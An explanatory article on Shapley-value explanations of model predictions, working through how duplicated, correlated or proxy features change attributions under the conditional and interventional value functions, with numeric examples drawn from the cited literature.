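# Feature grouping and the choice of players in Shapley explanations: how redundant features change attributions

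## Features as players in a game

Shapley explanations are a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's individual predictions. A model takes in a row of features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and existing debt, and outputs a number. A Shapley explanation divides that number among the features, giving each a positive or negative score called its attribution. The arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who produce something together might share the proceeds. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked it out in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009. The best-known method built on it is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

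Someone has to decide what counts as one feature before Shapley values can be computed. Splitting, merging or duplicating columns can change these values even when every prediction stays the same. Understanding how requires the Shapley formula and the steps that turn a prediction into a game.

### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players, N, and a value function, v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, meaning any subset of the players. This number is what the members of S can obtain by working together without the others. The empty coalition obtains nothing, so v(∅) = 0. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so a three-player game is defined by eight numbers. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which player 1 alone is worth 7, player 2 alone 11 and player 3 alone 14. Players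 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25.

The amount a player adds depends on which players are already there. Player 1 adds 7 alone but only 2 when joining players 2 and 3. To divide the 25 among the three players, Shapley's solution adds them one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in v (its marginal contribution), and averages each player's contributions over all possible orders.

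Three players can arrive in six orders. Each player comes first in two orders, last in two, and second in two, once behind each of the other players.

| | Adds when first (two orders) | Adds when second (one order each) | Adds when last (two orders) | Average over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 7 | 7 behind player 2, 7 behind player 3 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Player 2 | 11 | 11 behind player 1, 9 behind player 3 | 4 | 8.33 |
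| Player 3 | 14 | 14 behind player 1, 12 behind player 2 | 7 | 11.33 |

In symbols, with P for the set of players who arrive before player i:

φ(i) = average, over all n! orders, of v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the Shapley value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

The same quantity has a second form, which avoids listing orders. Many orders put the same people ahead of player i and differ only in how those people line up among themselves, and player i's contribution is identical in all of them. If S is the set of players ahead of i, its members can line up in |S|! ways and the players behind i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Collecting equal terms gives a weighted sum over coalitions:

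φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S that do not contain i

With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. Player 1 therefore gets 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3 = 5.33, as in the table. Every weight depends on the number of players, n.

### Four axioms, one list of players

Other rules would also divide the 25. What recommends Shapley's is a theorem: it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once.

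- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N), the value of all players together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games with the same players are added together, coalition by coalition, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of that player's scores in the two games.

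Shapley's original list had three conditions because a single "carrier" axiom combined efficiency and the null-player condition (Narahari, 2012, *The Shapley Value*, lecture notes).

The proof in those notes uses a simple game for each non-empty coalition D. In that game, a coalition has value 1 if it includes all of D and 0 otherwise. Players outside D are null players, so they get zero. The members of D are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Efficiency makes those scores sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|D|. Any game on the players N can be written as a weighted sum of these 2ⁿ − 1 simple games in exactly one way, so additivity fixes the scores in every game.

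Much of that argument depends on additivity, the condition with the least obvious appeal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game-theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without additivity, giving every player who is not null an equal share, here 8.33 each, would meet the other three conditions. Players 1 and 3 would then score the same, although player 3 alone is worth twice as much as player 1 alone.

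A more important limit of the theorem for feature grouping is that all four axioms apply to a fixed set of players N. Symmetry compares two players within one game, and additivity combines games with the same players. None of the axioms specifies how scores should change when two players merge or one splits in two. The theorem establishes that the Shapley value is unique for a given set of players, but it does not determine which players to use.

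### From a prediction to a game

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) names three things that a user must settle to make a game out of a prediction: the total payout, the players and the value function. The usual players are the model's input features, one per column of the data. The payout is the prediction f(x) for the case at hand, x, minus the average prediction over some population of cases. Subtracting the average makes v(∅) = 0, because with no feature known the average is all there is to go on. Efficiency then gives

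f(x) = average prediction + φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(n)

Kumar and colleagues read this equation as a set of answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than the average?" They add that the average can be an odd comparison, since the model may not predict it for any actual case. Some authors do not subtract the average from v, so v(∅) is not zero. This does not change the scores, because the formula uses only differences between values of v.

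The value function is harder to define. v(S) represents what the model would predict with only the features in S, but a model with ten inputs needs all ten to make a prediction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls this step "non-trivial", and Shapley methods differ most in how they do it. Two rules for handling the absent features are the most common.

The conditional rule averages the model's predictions over cases that share the known values. Writing xₛ for the values of the features in S and E for an average:

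v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ] − E[ f(X) ]

This is the form in which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) presents SHAP. The interventional rule keeps the known values fixed and fills in the absent features, X₋ₛ, from background data, whether or not the resulting combinations ever occur together:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ] − E[ f(X) ]

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the same expression without the subtraction. The conditional rule is also called "observational", and the interventional rule is also called "marginal".

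A small data set shows the difference. The model is f = 8A + 8B, where features A and B are each 0 or 1. Among eight background cases, three have A = B = 1, three have A = B = 0, one has only A = 1 and one has only B = 1, so the average prediction is 8. To explain the prediction of 16 for a case with A = B = 1, we need v(A).

The conditional rule averages the predictions for the four cases with A = 1. These are 16, 16, 16 and 8, so the average is 14 and v(A) = 6. The interventional rule uses all eight cases and sets A to 1 in each. B keeps its original value, which is 1 in half of them, so the average is 12 and v(A) = 4. The conditional rule gives 2 more because cases with A = 1 usually have B = 1 as well, so knowing A gives some information about B. If the features were statistically independent, the two rules would agree. Kumar and colleagues show that for a linear model with independent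 features, either rule gives each feature its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as the standard in the field, but notes that the conditional distributions it requires are typically unknown, so users have to approximate them. Software often uses the easier interventional rule instead. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP, the SHAP algorithm that works with any model, is meant to estimate the conditional expectation but samples the absent features as if they were independent of the present ones, which in effect computes the interventional version. For models made of decision trees, the SHAP library uses the interventional rule by default whenever the user supplies a reference data set, according to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and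 Pequignot, 2022). A chart of "SHAP values" can thus come from either game, and researchers disagree about which one is right.

### Two features in numbers

Suppose the average prediction is 50 and the model predicts 80 for this case, leaving 30 points to divide between two features, A and B. One of the two rules gives v(A) = 10, v(B) = 10 and v(A and B) = 30.

If A joins first, A adds 10 and B adds the remaining 20. If B joins first, the amounts are swapped. Each feature's average contribution is 15, and 50 + 15 + 15 = 80.

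Let a = v(A), b = v(B) and t = v(A and B). The interaction, I = t − a − b, is what the two features yield together beyond the sum of what each yields alone. Here it is 30 − 10 − 10 = 10. Feature A contributes a when it comes first and t − b when it comes second, which average to a + I/2. The same calculation gives b + I/2 for feature B. With two players, each therefore receives its stand-alone value plus half the interaction.

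The interaction can also be negative, when the features carry overlapping information about the prediction. In the eight-case example, the conditional rule gives a = b = 6 and t = 8, so I = −4 and each feature gets 4. The interventional rule gives a = b = 4 and I = 0, so each feature again gets 4. The two rules agree here because the example is symmetric, but they do not agree in general.

At the other extreme, the interaction between features may account for the entire change in output. Laberge and Pequignot consider a model that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are positive, and compare an input with two positive values against a single reference input with two negative ones. Neither feature alone moves the output from 0, both together move it to 1, and each gets 1/2. Kumar and colleagues extend the idea to a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. Every coalition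 short of the full set has value zero, so each feature receives exactly f(x)/d, even if one of them has a far larger value than the rest. They offer this as an objection to Shapley scores for non-additive models. It also shows that a feature's score can depend directly on d, the number of players.

### Newcomers who matter and newcomers who do not

Adding a player does not always change the other players' attributions. If the two-feature game gains a feature C that contributes nothing to any coalition, there are six orders instead of two. A comes before B in three of them and is credited with 10, and comes after B in the other three and is credited with 20. The position of C does not affect these amounts, so A still averages 15, as does B, and C gets zero.

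Laberge and Pequignot prove the general statement, which they call Dummy Reduction ("dummy" is another word for a null player). When a null player is removed from every order, each order of the remaining players appears equally often, so their average contributions don't change. In the weighted sum, the weights of a coalition S with and without the null player add up to the weight of S in the smaller game. Repeating this step removes any number of null players, so adding null players to a model's inputs doesn't change the other features' scores.

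Players who bring nothing new can still change the division, as one of Shapley's examples from 1967 shows. Some people own one left glove each, others own one right glove each, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. With one glove of each kind, the two owners get 50 cents apiece. If a second left glove is added, the total is still one dollar because there is only one right glove, but the right glove's owner now gets about 67 cents. A third left glove raises that to 75. The right glove's owner completes a pair on arrival unless he arrives first, which becomes less likely as the number of players grows. The extra left gloves add nothing to the total, but their owners are not null players, because each of them adds a dollar to any coalition that holds the right glove and no left one.

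Under the conditional rule, an exact copy of a feature adds nothing if it joins after the original, but as much as the original would have if it joins before it. Including the copy can therefore change every score in the game.

The effect of changing the players depends on the game. In another of Shapley's models, small landowners pool their plots and labour. He reports that splitting the players into smaller ones does not change the values significantly, provided that each player is already small compared with the whole. Shapley's players are people (landlords, peasants and owners of gloves), and the situation determines who they are before any calculation begins.

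A data set can be divided into players in more than one way. A person's region can fill one column or twenty columns of zeros and ones, height can appear in both centimetres and inches, and a text can be split into letters, words or paragraphs. Kumar and colleagues observe that the modeler has to decide which features count as players and which are redundant. The Shapley formula takes this choice as given.

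## What happens to the scores when a feature is copied

To show the effect of an exact copy, Kumar and colleagues start with a data set that has features A and B, then add a third feature, C, which always equals B. They use the conditional value function to explain a model f trained on all three features. They then define a second model, f′, which takes only A and B and passes B's value to f twice: f′(x_A, x_B) = f(x_A, x_B, x_B). Since C always equals B, the two models give the same prediction for every case that can occur. They differ only in the number of features that share the credit, which is three for f and two for f′.

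Knowing either B or C determines the other, so several coalitions have equal values. {B}, {C} and {B, C} all have value b, while {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C} all have value t. {A} has value a. These equalities hold whether f uses B, C or a mixture of both, because the conditional rule averages only over cases in which B and C agree. The interventional rule can include cases in which they differ, so the results below apply to the conditional game.

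### One copy and six joining orders

The table shows what each feature adds in each of the six possible orders.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | a | t − a | 0 |
| A, C, B | a | 0 | t − a |
| B, A, C | t − b | b | 0 |
| B, C, A | t − b | b | 0 |
| C, A, B | t − b | 0 | b |
| C, B, A | t − b | 0 | b |

A joins before both B and C in two orders out of six, and adds a. In the other four, B or C is already there, and A adds t − b. B comes first in two orders and adds b. It comes after A but before C in one order and adds t − a. In the remaining three orders C is already there, so B adds nothing. Averaging gives the equations of Kumar and colleagues:

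φ(A) = (1/3) a + (2/3) (t − b)

φ(B) = φ(C) = (1/3) b + (1/6) (t − a)

Without C, every weight is one half, so A and B get 15 each in the earlier example, where a = b = 10 and t = 30. When C, the copy of B, is included, A gets 16.67 and B and C get 6.67 each, or 13.33 together. A gains 1.67 points, although neither A nor any prediction has changed.

The size of that gain depends on the interaction, I = t − a − b. The copy raises A's score from a + I/2 to a + 2I/3 and changes the combined score of B and C from b + I/2 to b + I/3, so it moves a sixth of the interaction from B and C to A. Kumar and colleagues write that the attributions of both A and B change, and that B's two-player score equals neither its three-player score nor the sum of B's and C's. But if I is zero, A's score stays the same, and B and C together get what B got alone.

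*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses another form of the Shapley value that helps to explain the extra sixth. Each feature's score is a sum of interaction terms, and each term is divided equally among the features in it. With two features, A gets a + I/2. Adding C creates a second pair, A and C, with the same interaction, so A gets I/2 from each pair. The three-way term for A, B and C is −I, which corrects for counting the same interaction twice. The three features share this correction equally, so A's part is −I/3. A's score is therefore a + I − I/3, or a + 2I/3.

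Both copies still receive credit, even though each is redundant given the other. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even when the remaining features already contain its information. Attribution differs in this way from feature selection, where either copy could be dropped without loss.

The same weights appear in a game without a predictive model. *What makes you unique?* (Seiler, Mase and Owen, 2021) measures how well the columns of a data table identify a person. The players are the columns, and a coalition's value rises by one bit each time its columns halve the number of people who match. With two columns, a column's score is half of what it reveals alone plus half of what it adds to the other. When one column is duplicated, these weights become 1/3 and 1/6 for each copy, and 1/3 and 2/3 for the other column. The paper also gives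 a more plausible example of duplication than a column pasted twice by accident. In a table of transactions, email address and phone number can correspond almost one to one.

### Any number of copies

Kumar and colleagues stop at one copy. The formulas that follow are derived here, except where a source is named.

Let k be the number of identical B features, including the original. A adds a if it joins before all of them. If even one of them is already there, A adds t − b, which is the same as a + I. All k + 1 features are equally likely to come first, so A joins before every copy with probability 1/(k + 1). Its average contribution is therefore

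φ(A) = [1/(k + 1)] a + [k/(k + 1)] (a + I) = a + kI/(k + 1)

Efficiency gives the copies whatever remains of t:

all copies together = b + I/(k + 1)

By symmetry, each copy gets 1/k of that amount. Shapley's glove game is the case where a = b = 0 and t = 1 dollar, and in it the owner of the right glove gets k/(k + 1).

The next table compares two games with the same total. The features are complements in one game, where their interaction is positive (I = 10), and substitutes in the other, where it is negative (I = −10).

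| (a, b, t) | Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 30) | A | 15 | 16.67 | 18 |
| | All B copies together | 15 | 13.33 | 12 |
| | Each B copy | 15 | 6.67 | 3 |
| (20, 20, 30) | A | 15 | 13.33 | 12 |
| | All B copies together | 15 | 16.67 | 18 |
| | Each B copy | 15 | 8.33 | 4.5 |

Before any copying, A and B each score 15 in both games. Copying B raises A's score if the features are complements and lowers it if they are substitutes. In both games, more copies of B make it more likely that at least one of them joins before A. Among complements, the feature that joins second completes the combination and receives the extra 10 points, so A receives them more often. Among substitutes, the feature that joins second adds 10 points less because the first has already made part of the same contribution, so A receives the smaller amount more often.

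If A and B have zero interaction, the order in which they join doesn't affect how much each adds. For example, suppose the value is 10 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 30 with both. A then gets 10 however many copies of B there are. The copies of B split 20 equally, so two get 10 each and four get 5 each.

As k grows, the copies' total approaches b, their value alone, and each individual copy's score approaches zero. A's score approaches t − b, the amount A adds to what B already provides. Because the interaction I is split evenly before copying, copying can move at most half of it from one side to the other. The first copy moves I/6, a third of that maximum, and each further copy moves less than the one before.

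In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) give a formula for the copied player's total with any number of other players. With one other player, it reduces to b + I/(k + 1). They study submodular games, or games of substitutes, in which a player's contribution never increases as the coalition it joins grows. They prove that the total Shapley value of a player and its copies rises with each copy, by less each time, and approaches what the player is worth alone.

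One of their examples has three players. Player i adds 3 when it joins first, 2 on average when it joins second, and 1 when it joins last. Each amount has a weight of 1/3, so player i gets 2. Adding a copy of player i changes the weights for the pair's combined total to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which raises the total to 7/3. In any game with two other players, the first copy raises the total by a sixth of the difference between what the player adds when first and what it adds when last, so the total falls if the player adds more when last.

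Han and colleagues also computed the effect in a simulated problem with ten possible sites for a facility and ten customers, where each customer uses the best open site. They gave one site up to 50 extra copies. The combined score of that site and its copies kept rising towards the site's stand-alone value, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

A machine-learning experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) had the same result. Its players are parties who pool their data to train a classifier for the digits 0, 2 and 8, and a coalition's value is the accuracy of the resulting model. One party has data on 0 and 8, the other on 2 and 8. When the second party entered replicas of its data set, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. The formula above gives a rough estimate of the size of such a shift. Suppose a model trained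 on either party's data alone classifies two-thirds of the digits correctly, and a model trained on both parties' data classifies them all correctly. Then a = b = 2/3, t = 1 and I = −1/3, and each party starts with half the total value. With the original and four replicas, the replicating party would have 61 per cent and the honest one 39.

In real data, columns are more often near-copies than exact copies, and Han and colleagues give a bound for this case. Suppose each near-copy adds as much as the original to any coalition that contains none of the others, and at most a small amount ε to any coalition that contains at least one. Then the near-copies' total exceeds the total for exact copies by at most ε times the number of near-copies, so a little noise in the duplicate column doesn't make the effect of copying disappear.

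### Rankings and signs

Copying a feature can change which feature has the highest score, which is often what people look for in an explanation. With (10, 16, 26), where I is zero, A gets 10 and B gets 16, so B ranks first. If the data set contains B twice, each copy gets 8 and A ranks first with an unchanged 10. When there is no interaction and both scores are positive, including B twice puts A first whenever B's original score is less than twice A's.

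In that example, adding the two copies' scores together restores the original order, but this doesn't always work. With (10, 12, 32), the interaction is 10, and B scores 17 to A's 15. After B is copied once, A scores 16.67 and the two B features total 15.33, so even B's combined score is now lower than A's. Treating the copies as a single player from the start would keep the original scores of 17 and 15.

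Copying a feature can also change the sign of its score. Suppose B alone lowers the prediction by 4 points, A alone raises it by 10, and both together raise it by 16. The interaction is again 10, which gives A 15 and B 1. If B is copied once, A gets 16.67, and B and its copy get −0.33 each. A reader would conclude from the first chart that B pushed the prediction up slightly and from the second that B pushed it down, although both charts explain the same prediction. Kumar and colleagues raise a related worry that the figures in a fairness audit would depend on whether a perfect proxy for a sensitive feature counts as a separate player.

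### Copies on both sides

A data set may contain several versions of A as well. Let there be j identical A features and k identical B features. Once one A has joined, the other A features add nothing, and the same is true of the B features. The division of the interaction therefore depends only on which side supplies the very first player. An A comes first with probability j/(j + k), and the A side then gets a. Otherwise a B comes first, and the A side gets a + I. The averages are

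all A copies together = a + kI/(j + k)

all B copies together = b + jI/(j + k)

Each side's share of the interaction is proportional to the number of copies on the other side. With equal numbers, each side gets half of I, as it would without any copies. Doubling every column in a two-feature data set therefore halves each column's score but leaves both totals unchanged. Doubling only one column also changes the totals, unless I is zero.

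Identical features are perfect substitutes. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers, A and B, who offer the same feature and each get half of the payment. If seller A copies her feature and offers it twice, each of the three identical features gets a third of the payment, so A gets two thirds and B gets one third. A seller's income therefore depends on how many of the identical features she offers. The formula gives the same result with a = b = t = 1 and I = −1. Seller A's total is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and seller B's is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

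A column can also duplicate the information in all the other columns. Seiler and colleagues consider a database key, such as a row number, that is different for every subject. They insert the key at a random position in each order of the original players. Players that come before the key add as much as they did without it, but players that come after it add nothing, because the key has already identified the subject.

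Their argument also works for predictions under the conditional rule, since the key determines the value of every feature and therefore the prediction. Adding the key to the game (10, 10, 30) reduces A and B from 15 to 6.67 each and gives the key 16.67. In the game (20, 20, 30), A and B get 8.33 each and the key gets 13.33. The key gets the highest score in both games, even if the model never reads it.

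### Interaction from the model and from the data

The direction of the change depends on the sign of I, which has two possible sources. One is the model's own formula. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a product of independent features with mean zero. For two features, f = x_A × x_B, and neither feature contributes anything alone, so the interaction is the entire prediction. When x_A = 5 and x_B = 6, the prediction is 30, and each feature gets 15. If B is copied once, A gets 20 and B and its copy get 5 each, so a sixth of the prediction moves from B to A.

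Interaction can also arise when the model only adds its inputs. In the earlier data set of eight cases, the model was f = 8A + 8B, and the conditional rule gave an interaction of I = −4 and a score of 4 for each feature. Adding a copy of B to the data set lowers A's score to 3.33 and raises the combined score of B and its copy to 4.67.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the same effect of correlation in linear models with normally distributed inputs. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives v(S) for linear models with and without dependence. For a linear model, v(S) depends on an absent feature only through its average given the features that are present.

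With two features, the calculation takes a few lines. Let f = x_A + x_B, where both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and have correlation r. The average prediction is zero. Someone who knows x_A expects x_B to be r × x_A on average, so

v(A) = x_A + r x_A = (1 + r) x_A

v(B) = (1 + r) x_B

v(A and B) = x_A + x_B

Subtracting the first two lines from the third gives

I = −r (x_A + x_B)

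With the model's formula fixed, the correlation r alone determines whether its features act as complements or substitutes. When x_A = x_B = 1, the prediction is 2 and each feature gets 1 before any copying. If r = 0.5, then I = −1, and adding one copy of B reduces A to 0.83 and raises the B total to 1.17. If r = −0.5, then I = 1, and the copy raises A to 1.17 and reduces the B total to 0.83. If r = 0, the totals don't change.

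When the interaction I is positive, copying a feature lowers its signed total. For a prediction below the average, this can move the total further from zero, which most readers would call a bigger influence. For example, with x_A = x_B = −1 and r = 0.5, I is +1 and the scores are all negative. One copy of B changes the B total from −1 to −1.17.

Enouen and Liu avoid this difficulty by classifying interactions over the whole data set. They call an interaction redundant if its term has a negative covariance with the prediction, and synergistic if the covariance is positive. In the example here, the covariance is −r times the variance of f, so positively correlated features are redundant whatever the model predicts. Negatively correlated features count as synergistic, even though the model only adds them. Enouen and Liu stress that the Shapley value alone cannot be used to distinguish synergy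 from redundancy, because it divides both kinds of term equally among the features involved. For example, the games (10, 10, 30) and (20, 20, 30) have the same Shapley values.

Most real cases will mix the two sources. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, split each conditional contribution into the direct effect of setting a feature and the effect of what that feature reveals about the others. As an example of interaction inside a model they give a sum with an added product, x_A + x_B + x_A x_B. Let the product have a weight c, keep the standard normal features with correlation r, and again take the case x_A = x_B = 1. Then a = b = 1 + r and t = 2 + c(1 − r), which gives

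I = c(1 − r) − 2r

The first part comes from the product in the model and shrinks as the features become more alike. The second comes from the overlap in the data. With r = 0.5 and c = 2, the two parts cancel exactly. A and B get 1.5 each before copying. Afterward, A still gets 1.5, and B and its copy get 0.75 each. The totals don't change, even though the features interact in the model and are correlated in the data. With c = 1, the overlap part is larger and copying raises B's total, while with c = 3, the product part is larger and copying lowers it.

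Checking the model's form is therefore not enough to rule out an effect on the totals. Enouen and Liu suggest testing whether to trust Shapley explanations on a data set by training a generalized additive model, which adds up separate functions of single features, and checking whether it matches the original model's accuracy. The plain sum x_A + x_B passes this test because it is already such a model, yet copying B still moves credit between the two sides whenever r and the prediction are both nonzero. This is consistent with their proof that some additive models have interactions under the conditional rule once features are correlated.

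## Whether credit follows information or the model's own computation

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. The model computes f = x₁, so it never uses x₂. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, calculate conditional and interventional Shapley values for this model. Both inputs are 1 in half of the cases, so the average prediction is 1/2. In those cases the prediction is 1, and the Shapley values divide the 1/2 above the average between the inputs. The conditional rule gives each input 1/4, because knowing either one is enough to know the prediction. The interventional rule gives x₁ the whole 1/2 and x₂ nothing.

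The previous section's results on copying apply to the conditional rule. Some researchers consider it a fault that this rule gives credit to a copy the model doesn't use, while others think two features with the same information deserve the same score. Both sides keep every feature as a separate player but disagree about what a player should get credit for.

### Equal credit for equal information

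*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* justifies using the conditional average to estimate the prediction from the features in S alone, because it minimizes the expected squared error. Adding either of two exact copies to S gives the same estimate, so the copies contribute equally. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) interprets the symmetry axiom to mean that features that are "identically informative" about the prediction should get equal scores.

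People who hold the same view object to how the interventional rule fills in absent features from background data. Features in observational data are very rarely independent, so this creates cases that could not exist. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* warns that the resulting explanations can be very misleading, even for a simple linear model.

Statistics also has a precedent for sharing credit among correlated predictors. As Kumar and colleagues recount, in 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin proposed applying the Shapley value to linear regression. The players are the predictors, and v(S) is the R² of a regression fitted on the predictors in S, which is the share of the outcome's variance it explains. If C is a copy of B, a regression on B fits as well as a regression on both, so the same coalitions have equal values in this game as in the conditional game.

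Sharing credit appeals to people who work with correlated predictors because the shares vary less between samples than regression coefficients do. Suppose B and C have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.6 with the outcome, and all three variables have variance 1. An ordinary regression gives B and C a coefficient of 0.31 each, with an R² of 0.37. In a second sample, only the correlations with the outcome differ, at 0.62 for B and 0.58 for C. The coefficients become 0.71 and −0.09, so C's effect seems to have changed direction. The Shapley shares of R² only move from 0.18 each to 0.22 and 0.17. They are steadier because each share gives half the weight to the predictor's R² on its own, which hardly differs between the samples.

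The regression game refits the model for every subset of predictors and divides the fit to the whole data set, while a Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a fixed model. The regression precedent therefore supports sharing credit when the question is how well each predictor accounts for the outcome, but it is less relevant to how a particular model arrived at a particular prediction.

Another argument for the conditional rule concerns proxies, features that stand in for others. In redlining, lenders refused applicants from certain neighbourhoods, which stood in for race. A model can do the same with postcodes even if race is not an input. The conditional rule can then give race a nonzero score, but only if someone lists race as a player.

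*True to the Model or True to the Data?* compares the two rules using health survey data on 25,535 people in the United States. A linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) is not an input, so the interventional rule gives it zero credit. The conditional rule gives BMI credit once it is added as a player, and the other features become relatively less important. A sensitive feature that a developer deliberately left out would show up in the same way. The paper concedes that an auditor could also look for proxies by checking correlations, without any Shapley values.

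### What sharing does to an audit

The more features carry the same information, the less credit each one gets. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe how the scores of highly dependent features can become so small that informative features fall to the bottom of the ranking, while less useful but independent ones rise.

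In an audit, the score of a sensitive feature therefore depends on which of its proxies are on the list. Kumar and colleagues raise this worry. For example, let B be a sensitive feature, C its perfect proxy, and A a feature independent of both. The model is f = 10A + 20C, and in the case being explained, all three features are one unit above their averages. A second model, f = 10A + 20B, makes the same predictions but uses B instead of C. A gets 10 in every version, and the other scores are as follows.

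| Model uses | Players | B and C, conditional | B and C, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, C | C gets 20 | C gets 20 |
| A and C | A, B, C | 10 and 10 | 0 and 20 |
| A and C | A, B, C and two more copies of C | 5 and 5 | 0 and 20 |
| A and B | A, B, C | 10 and 10 | 20 and 0 |

Under the conditional rule, an organisation could cut B's score from 10 to 5 by listing two more proxies, without changing the model. The conditional scores are also the same for a model that uses B and one that uses only its proxy. The interventional scores differ, but they give B zero in the proxy model, even though both models treat every applicant identically.

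Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, focus on the opposite danger, that shared credit makes a biased model look less biased. Their example is a moving company that recommends hiring applicants if they are men and ignores whether they can lift. In the data, 10 per cent of applicants are women, none of whom lifts well, 40 per cent are men who do not lift well, and 50 per cent are men who do. The average recommendation is 0.9, and a man who lifts well scores 1, which leaves 0.1 to divide between sex and lifting. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so the conditional rule gives the two features 0.05 each, and a reader would think that the company cares about both equally. The interventional rule gives sex 0.10 and lifting zero.

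*The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a false alarm of the same kind. If a rule forbids using a feature and the model complies, the feature may still get a large conditional score, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The alarm is false if the rule is only meant to keep the column out of the model, but it may be justified if the rule is meant to prevent decisions that follow the column's information.

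Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. The simplest method is to average the model's predictions over the training rows that match the known feature values. When features are continuous, often no other row matches, so a single feature identifies the case. Every feature then behaves like the database key in the previous section, and they all get the same score whatever the model computes.

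*The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a linear model of diabetes progression that was trained on data from 442 patients and uses only three of its ten features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gives all ten features identical conditional scores. Counting similar rows as matches avoids this result, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be. Better estimates of the conditional distribution should help with the noise, but an exact copy of a feature would still get credit because it carries the same information as the original.

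### Credit only for inputs the function uses

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional rule by distinguishing the features of a person or object from the inputs of a program. A person's height in centimetres always agrees with their height in inches. But a user can type 180 in the centimetres field and 60 in the inches field, and the program will still return an output, which depends only on what is in the fields. We can measure how much one field matters by setting it to a value and letting the other fields vary as they usually do, which is what the interventional rule does.

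In causal terms, the interventional rule computes the expected output after an intervention rather than an observation. It requires knowing only that the inputs determine the output, not how the features affect one another in the world. Janzing and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP, which in effect uses this rule, was already computing the right quantity. In their view, methods that estimate the conditional average more accurately, including those in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, estimate the wrong quantity.

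*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* shows that the conditional Shapley values of two correlated features equal the average of two causal explanations, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. It therefore objects that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation. When two columns record the same height, neither causes the other, so both explanations would be false.

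A defender of the conditional rule can answer that v(S) is only the prediction someone who knows the features in S should expect from the model, not a causal quantity. A person can work out a height in inches from the height in centimetres, though neither causes the other. The objection therefore applies most strongly when readers take a conditional score as the effect of changing a feature.

The Shapley axioms apply to v, so they cannot settle whether credit should follow information or the model's own computation. In the opening example, v({2}) is 1/2 in the conditional game, so the unused input is not a null player and its score of 1/4 breaks no axiom. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* therefore states a separate requirement that an input should get zero if it never changes the output of the function f, whatever the other inputs are. The conditional rule does not meet this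 requirement. Merrick and Taly prove that the interventional rule meets it for any background data.

Under the interventional rule, adding a copy C of feature B that the model does not use leaves the other scores unchanged, because C is a null player. But this result assumes that the function stays the same. A model trained on data containing both B and C may use either one or combine them, and the data cannot show which combination is right.

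### Three functions that agree on the data

Let A, B and C each be 0 or 1, with B and C always equal. The functions x_A x_B, x_A x_B x_C and x_A max(x_B, x_C) then make the same prediction in every case that occurs: 1 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The next table gives scores for the prediction at (1, 1, 1), with (0, 0, 0) as the only background case. Merrick and Taly show that interventional scores for a larger background data set are averages of such single-background scores.

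| Function | Output at (1, 1, 0) | Output at (1, 0, 1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_A x_B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x_A x_B x_C | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x_A max(x_B, x_C) | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A gets credit when its arrival changes the output from 0 to 1. For x_A x_B, this happens when A comes after B, which is in half of the orderings. For the product of all three, A must come last, and for the function with the maximum, A must come after at least one of the others. A's score therefore ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, although the three functions make the same predictions on real data.

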